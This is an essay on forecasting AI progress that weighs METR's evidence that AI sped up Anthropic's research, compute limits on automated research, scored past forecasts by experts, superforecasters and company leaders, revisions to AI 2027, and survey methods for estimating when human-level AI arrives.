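METR's study mostly supports the step from capability to labour. A moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in how much useful work AI did, and Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to. His view of the step from labour to total effort changed only slightly. The step from effort to capability also looks a little stronger, because reinforcement learning made progress easier to achieve. A reader who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to attribute more of it to this last step.

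Davidson took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. This is well short of the six years of progress in one year that Patel expects. Patel's forecast therefore depends on progress continuing to accelerate, as well as on AI that can do the research.

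### Experiments and scarce computing power

An AI agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still takes time to run. If coding used to take half of research time, making it instant can at most double output, according to a comment on a model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa. More and more of the remaining time will go to waiting for chips.

Economists who hold the strictest view think research can't speed up unless compute grows faster. Davidson argues that the recent acceleration rules this out, because growth in labour sped up and growth in compute didn't. Compute could still become a limit later. The next table shows why, using Cotra's assumption and two others in which labour is a poorer substitute for compute. In all three, compute follows its earlier trend.

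| Increase in research labour | Cotra's assumption | Pace can never exceed 4 times | Pace can never exceed 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 | 2 |

(The limited versions use pace = ((1 + L^(−r)) ÷ 2)^(−1/r), where L is the increase in labour and r is 0.5 for a limit of 4 and 1 for a limit of 2.)

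The columns barely differ when labour triples. When it grows tenfold, the gap between them is still no larger than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. With a hundred times as much labour, research goes ten times as fast in one column but is stuck at twice the old pace in another. We therefore can't learn much from Anthropic's experience up to October 2026 about how research will go once AI supplies nearly all the labour.

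*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress and found none, whether in computing power or in data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says the finding covers the next year. This is evidence against an early limit, although Anthropic redacted the details behind it.

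AI agents also take up chips that could be running experiments. The heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. dprkay guesses that the real cost may be a tenth of the listed price, which would leave room for only a few more doublings. The real cost would then be about $750 a day, and three doublings would raise it to $6,000, or about $2.2 million a year for each researcher. Companies might spend that much on AI for their best researchers, and they can also find ways to use fewer tokens.

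Some experiments can't be shrunk to save compute. Davidson mentions methods that help only in large models, so a test on a small model wouldn't show their benefit. If much progress depends on such methods, automated researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs.

Scarce compute would slow work on some obstacles more than on others. Researchers can test a method for learning from fewer examples on a small model within hours, so automated research might make quick progress there. Checking whether an agent keeps improving over six months at a job takes much longer, unless a simulated job is a good enough substitute. Robots also have to practise with real objects, and better software cannot speed up physical events such as a glass falling.

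### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, returned to their old disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November. They discussed whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel reports Erdil's estimate as around 20%, and Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years.

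Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he wasn't certain. He said that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data would then "melt away relatively quickly".

Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, later than most of the forecasts the METR study influenced, but he still expected large changes soon. By the end of 2027, he expected AI to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median implies a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. If he gave at most a 20% chance to an explosion in the next three years, at least 30% must fall on full automation by another route or at a later date before 2040.

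Kokotajlo and Erdil differ because they disagree about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. Suppose a company had a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would use both more efficiently to make still better AI. Kokotajlo thinks this would probably continue long enough to transform AI within a few years. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that the improvements would continue through many factors of ten, enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. If he is right, how soon AI gains its missing abilities will depend largely on how fast companies can build data centres and collect new data.

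## How trend forecasts and expert judgements have fared

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts will take years to score, but many older ones can already be checked. Since 2022, people, including experts, have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. The best-known predictions that AI would soon take over a whole job have mostly been premature.

### The surprise in mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Ignorance of AI can't explain the researchers' error, because everyone surveyed had published at a leading AI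 venue, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* notes.

People who forecast regularly chose earlier dates. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, has a stricter test, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave about a one-in-four chance of this happening before 2030. Todd says formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so the question may stay open for some time.

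In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The 277 experts who answered that round included economists and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

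If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their 60% forecast for 2040 gave about a 6% chance to the first year, when the Navier–Stokes result came. The early solution doesn't by itself refute their forecast. Todd gave a 7% chance to a solution by the end of 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He had expected AI to find it much harder to produce new insights than to solve difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right. He predicted such progress in July 2025, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

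### Experts and superforecasters

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, researchers scored forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Both groups underestimated AI, however, and the superforecasters did so by more, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

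Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

Superforecasters no longer lag behind the experts so clearly. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports few differences between the two groups on the institute's panel, though experts tended to expect more progress where they disagreed. The institute also reports that in the spring of 2026, when METR's time horizon at 80% success stood at 1.5 hours, the panel's median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

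Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months means doubling about every seven months. The experts had therefore roughly extended METR's original trend, although METR had been reporting faster growth since January. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours in May, about when the survey closed. Even at the old rate, that figure would pass six hours by the end of the year.

The two groups also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts 2030, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress. Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027 at the old growth rate, and sooner at the new one.

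ForecastBench, which tests how well AI predicts real events, also allows a direct comparison between a trend and a panel. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend in past scores and expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters, when asked in February 2026, gave a median of 2028 for AI to beat them on it. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably drawn level by that summer.

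The trend gave the better date, but it's not clear that AI can forecast as well as the best people. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024 and that many of the questions, such as those about the weather, suit a machine with plenty of data. In live contests on Metaculus, the top human forecasters were still beating individual AI systems in May, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

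### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasters who took the recent trend seriously predicted AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI and were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

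| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
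| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which some respondents had not yet seen.)

The survey's respondents were nearly exact on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two, which is surprising for a group so optimistic about AI. This was partly because the survey gave them a revenue figure from August 2024. Many assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year, but even with an up-to-date figure and threefold growth, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

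The survey also shows that a later forecast is not necessarily more accurate. These people had correctly predicted that AI would reach 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. More than half a year after they made that forecast, in August 2025, Todd joined the institute's panel and predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

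### Todd's scorecard

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Reviewing the article in October 2026, he judged that about three of its projections for the end of the year were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the five formal forecasts he scored from the panel, three had results within his stated range. The other two, on FrontierMath and the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow. He had expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts and superforecasters, but it reached 53% a year early.

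He admits to two mistakes in method. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but if a score grows by a constant ratio, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Not all his forecasts were too slow. He expected the leading AI companies to have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

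Most of Todd's figures agree with their sources, but two of his claims need qualifying. He writes that most people expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Three hours was the general public's median forecast. Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours, fell slightly short of what the experts and superforecasters expected by December. Todd also ranks superforecasters below experts. Superforecasters did worse on AI in the 2022 tournament, but their forecast for eight-hour tasks now looks better than the experts'.

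### Baumann's estimate from 2018

In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of extreme future suffering, estimated a 1–2% chance of human-level AI within ten years. That period runs to late 2028, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but his reasons for it can already be checked. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of a similar event before 2028.

His main reason was that he saw too few ground-breaking results. He gave the example of a system that could play many games well after training on a single game. Within two years, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after learning only to predict text. This is the kind of transfer between tasks he was looking for, though not quite the example he described.

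Baumann thought progress was unlikely to speed up. He reasoned that there was already a lot of excitement about AI, and that money can't do much if talented researchers are scarce. He also mentioned arguments that interest in AI was about to collapse. Spending on AI has instead grown enormously, and much of it has gone to computing power rather than researchers.

One of Baumann's arguments still holds. Some people gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in the decade simply because nobody knew when it would come. Baumann replied that the same reasoning would give 10% to a nuclear catastrophe, a breakdown of the financial system and many other dramatic events. If ten such events were independent, the chance of at least one in the decade would be 65%, far more than history suggests.

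One commenter on the post did better. He gave at least a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would be at about human level on nearly all precisely specified tasks. He also offered to bet that within about a decade AI would pass many of the hardest tests then in use, including high-school mathematics and news writing that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. AI did both years before the decade was up. Another commenter said he would be very impressed by an AI that learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero matched or beat human players on at least half of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each.

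### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI soon did well on the part of a radiologist's job that researchers could score. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its system detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a small group of radiologists. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, Deena Mousa wrote that year in the magazine Works in Progress. Mousa cites a finding that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and colleagues and decide which scans to do. AI tools often did worse in hospitals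 that had not supplied their training data, and law and insurance made it hard to use them without a doctor.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten years he allowed have now passed. AI has become a common tool in radiology, but a hospital that had followed his advice would be short of staff.

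Forecasts for self-driving cars were also too early, but those cars now exist. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's car project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. Elon Musk's forecast was further off. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla did not start a paid service until June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

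Waymo provided roughly 15 million rides in several American cities in 2025, but Americans make that many car journeys in less than an hour. Brin's forecast came true three years late if he meant the first public service, and has yet to come true if he meant one that most people could use. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same ambiguity.

These examples are famous partly because they went wrong, and a similarly hand-picked example shows the opposite error. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine might beat the top players in ten years, but AlphaGo did it in two.

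A fairer test uses every question in a survey. In 2016, the year of Hinton's remark, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their predictions after the release of ChatGPT and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". AI had started to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. So researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress, and the large errors came when progress sped up after the survey.

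### What company leaders predicted

Late in 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, since the best models at that point couldn't do most office jobs. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That hasn't happened as 2026 nears its end, but it could still happen in 2027.

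Anthropic later gave a narrower date for powerful AI, early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a checkable prediction and puts its probability at about 6%. The post also gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date.

Amodei's shorter forecasts have fared a bit better. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was far from true of code in general, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This fits a rule of thumb from Todd, who found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

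When leaders predict events too early, the size of the error can depend on how far ahead they are looking. If the delay is a few months, it hardly affects a forecast for 2027. If events take up to three times as long as leaders say, a forecast of two years could mean six. Six-month predictions can't show which pattern is right, because both give nearly the same answer over that period.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a longer set of predictions in a 2024 essay, including AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, a forum writer graded eight of them in a scorecard named after the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026). The writer judged that three were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one was clearly wrong, his prediction that freely available models would fall behind.

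### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The team meant 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it as a forecast that human-level AI would probably arrive by then. The team's medians were later, because each forecast had a long tail. Someone might give 15% to 2027, more than to any other year, and still put half of the total probability after 2031. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the main points and filled in details it knew were unlikely.

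AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' past medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
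| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the January dates as a dramatic retreat, partly because they compared the old mode with the new medians. The forecast actually moved by two to four years, partly because of a new forecasting model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

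METR's study of Anthropic then contradicted this part. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the study that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive by the end of 2028. In November, all of the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original scenario will have been more accurate than the careful revision that followed it.

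In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable quantities in the AI 2027 scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, far more than the $38 billion the scenario predicted for its leading company.

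Todd's article and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) both give the pace as 70–90%. But the team dropped some old predictions for that August update, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the slow ones. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from dropping those predictions.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by the world's pace gives a date for each event. An event set 24 months after the start takes 32 months if the world moves at 75% of the scenario's speed. Using this method, the team expected the automation of coding in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. But one average pace hides large differences between the items. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, while AI's contribution to research, which matters most to later events in the scenario, was well behind in August.

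A forecaster who already takes all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Yet Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in 2025, with almost every revision moving earlier. AI researchers' median for machines that could do every task also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Such long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that people accepted the evidence of fast progress too slowly. The *AI 2027* forecasts then moved later for most of a year before moving earlier again, so forecasters can also overcorrect.

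### Evidence from other technologies

AI's record is too short to show whether trend forecasts are generally more accurate than expert forecasts, but energy technologies have a longer record. In 2021, Jing Meng and three colleagues compared the two methods in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Researchers had previously asked experts to forecast the costs of energy technologies such as solar power. For six technologies that also had good records of past costs, Meng and colleagues calculated what simple trend models would have predicted from the data available at the time. They then compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

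Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models' forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the real cost more often. But costs fell faster than in nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, probably because governments had begun to support these technologies heavily.

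The errors in AI forecasts since 2024 look similar. In April 2025, o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Extending METR's trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, gives 6 hours a year later. Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours, almost three times that forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Many experts would have forecast an even shorter horizon than the trend did.

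The comparison supports using trends to forecast quantities such as cost per watt. Like the genome example, though, it doesn't show what level of such a quantity would count as human-level AI.

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied how quickly trend forecasts go wrong, in "How predictable is technological progress?" (2016). They had cost records for 66 technologies. For many starting years in the past, they fitted a trend to the data before that year and checked how far it missed afterwards. In the simplest version of their model, costs fall at a steady average rate with random good and bad years, and the variance of the forecast error is

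variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, m is how many years of data it rests on, and σ is how much the yearly change varies, measured on a logarithmic scale. The τ comes from the good and bad years still ahead. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the average rate imperfectly, an error that builds up every year. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the variance, as a multiple of σ.

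| Years ahead | With 7 years of data | With 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

METR's record covers about seven years, but the faster growth covers only about two. If the number of doublings in a year typically varies by one, a forecast that extends the fast rate for three years would typically be off by 2.7 doublings, or about 10 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Over ten years it would be off by nearly eight doublings, or more than two years. Using the whole record reduces the random error but mixes in an older rate that may no longer apply.

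These error estimates are probably too small. Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to affect later ones, which makes long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula implies. The formula also assumes that the underlying average rate is constant, but the rate in METR's data has roughly doubled.

### Limits of the record

Forecasts of when an event will happen can only look too slow at first. Take 100 events, each with an even chance of happening within ten years and the same chance every year, and suppose forecasters know this exactly. After one year, about seven of the events will have happened. All seven will seem to have come early, while the other 93 questions stay open. A Millennium problem solved in 2026 counts against the forecasters at once, but if AI had not solved one, nobody could have scored the question about 2040 until 2040. Questions with a fixed date, such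 as the score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, don't have this bias. Forecasts on these questions have a more mixed record, though many were also too slow.

The misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem also share a cause, which is that reinforcement learning worked surprisingly well on problems with checkable answers. Someone who had foreseen that would have done well on all four, so together they count for more than one observation but far fewer than four independent ones.

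The evidence from earlier periods is different. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a respectable record for specific claims about the next twelve months, but these counts don't show whether the wrong predictions overestimated or underestimated progress.

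Few of the scored questions concern whether AI can do a job. Revenue is an exception, and forecasts of 2025 revenue were much too low. The share of tasks done with AI's help was also higher than expected, reaching 5.7% by the end of 2025 compared with a typical forecast of 4%. Neither figure measures whether AI could do the rest of the work.

Predicting AI test scores correctly, even for years, is weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right. The survey that Epoch AI scored shows this most clearly. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Lifland and Erdil also differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, mainly because they disagree about what high test scores imply.

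## How much weight insiders' assessments deserve

An engineer who has spent six months trying to stop an AI agent from forgetting its instructions knows how it fails and which fixes came closest to working. Forecasters can't get this knowledge from test scores. But she may have little more idea than an outsider of when someone will solve the problem, because diagnosing a failure is a different skill from predicting how long it will last.

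### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a good plan straight away without comparing it with others. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying people's errors, including his own. As a young army psychologist, he felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

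By 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert needs a lot of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who look after sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders get plenty of feedback, but they can't learn much from it because a share's price already reflects any reliable public sign of where it is heading.

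Many experts meet these conditions for only part of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be bad at spotting fraud. People often feel just as confident outside their expertise as within it, so their confidence doesn't show where their expertise ends.

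AI engineers meet both conditions when they report what fails now. They can change a prompt, see the result within minutes and try again hundreds of times. They can often test the cause of a failure too, for example by giving an agent missing information and checking whether the mistake disappears. They can also make some forecasts from experiments. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

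Nobody gets frequent, prompt feedback on their predictions of when researchers will overcome a major obstacle. A long career might include a dozen such obstacles, and it can take years to find out whether a guess about one of them was right. By then, budgets and methods have changed. Feedback can be missing even for judgements about the present. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

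When the available evidence predicts an outcome only weakly, simple statistical rules often do better than experts because they use the evidence consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Extending a trend is one such rule, but these rules also need a measurable outcome, a good number of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. A forecast of next year's time horizon comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, but a forecast of human-level AI doesn't, because there are no past cases and people disagree about what would count.

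### Hanson's survey

A forecaster could instead ask insiders only about the progress they have seen and do the extrapolating separately. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried this in 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his old field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few veterans he asked at a conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to other experts he met, and their answers varied much more:

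| Researcher | Field | Year asked | Progress in twenty years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
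| Timothy Meese | Early vision | 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Hanson wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise define it around whatever had gone well since.

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed, then

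years remaining = T/f − T

If the field has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, it needs another 380 years at that rate, or another 180 if it has covered 10%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at the current rate, and perhaps many centuries.

The answers about language have held up poorly. Cardie's 20% implies another 80 years and Kautz's 10% another 180, but AI systems passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, in early 2021. Dollar's answer about grasping has held up much better, as robot hands are still clumsy. Cardie and Kautz may have judged past progress in language quite fairly. The mistake was to assume that progress would continue at the same speed, when Kautz had already noticed that the speed was changing.

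#### The clash with other surveys

When AI researchers were asked directly for a date, they typically said human-level AI was thirty or forty years away. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed nine possible explanations for the clash between these answers and the ones Hanson got by asking about past progress. Hanson's sample was small and may have contained too many people from slow fields. He also asked his questions in conversation, and people may have been inclined to agree with him. Another possible explanation is that people asked for a date take the inside view, which tends to be too optimistic, while people asked about past progress take the outside view.

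Other explanations would make the two kinds of answer compatible. A few fast-moving fields might be enough to produce human-level AI, or researchers might have good reasons to expect faster progress. They might also count steady exponential growth as "no acceleration". Or one of the questions could be too hard for anyone to answer meaningfully.

A larger survey allowed a partial test. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much progress their field had made since they joined it, and *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (AI Impacts, 2020) extrapolated from their answers using Hanson's method.

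| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

When the 2016 survey asked directly for the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was also 36 years from 2020. So in this survey, asking about past progress didn't produce the later date that the inside-view explanation would suggest. The exact match may be a coincidence, since other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent answers.

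Experience explains some of the difference between the surveys, because Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. But veterans and newcomers can get very different answers from the same facts. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance to human level in five years, then 2%, 4% and 8% in the next three five-year periods. Someone who was there for all twenty years has seen 15% and, by Hanson's method, would expect the rest to take another 113 years. Someone who joined for the last five years has seen 8%, which implies another 53 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 13 years.

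In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. The veterans' long estimates may therefore come from averaging in the slow early years rather than from a better understanding of the difficulties. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress. The most experienced group had only eight people, too few to show which explanation is right.

### How much the wording matters

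In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the every-task and every-occupation forecasts are 69 years apart, over five times the change in the every-task forecast after the release of ChatGPT. One possible reason for the gap is that the people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to choose a later date than thinking about machines in general.

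The surveys also ask for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents get a probability, such as 50%, and name a year, while others get a number of years, such as twenty, and name a probability. The second method tends to produce later dates. If people had a settled forecast, both methods should give the same result. Many respondents probably work out an answer on the spot, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the median as the result of 2,000 careful analyses.

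### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report on the field's future (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the forecasts of AI company leaders such as Amodei, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

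The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because the AAAI question didn't ask for a date. A researcher who expects a new method next year could agree with the 76% and still expect human-level AI by 2030. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and people could reasonably disagree about whether training them with much more reinforcement learning counts as scaling or as a new approach. "Unlikely" might also mean 5% to one person and 30% to another.

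Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). AAAI warns in its report that the embodied AI group was self-selected. The 76% therefore can't be read as the view of all 475 respondents, let alone of AI researchers in general.

Another survey result is easier to compare with later events. Among those who answered questions about reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics are mainly neural networks, although symbolic software often checks their proofs. The symbolic share of their techniques is hard to quantify, but it looks like less than half.

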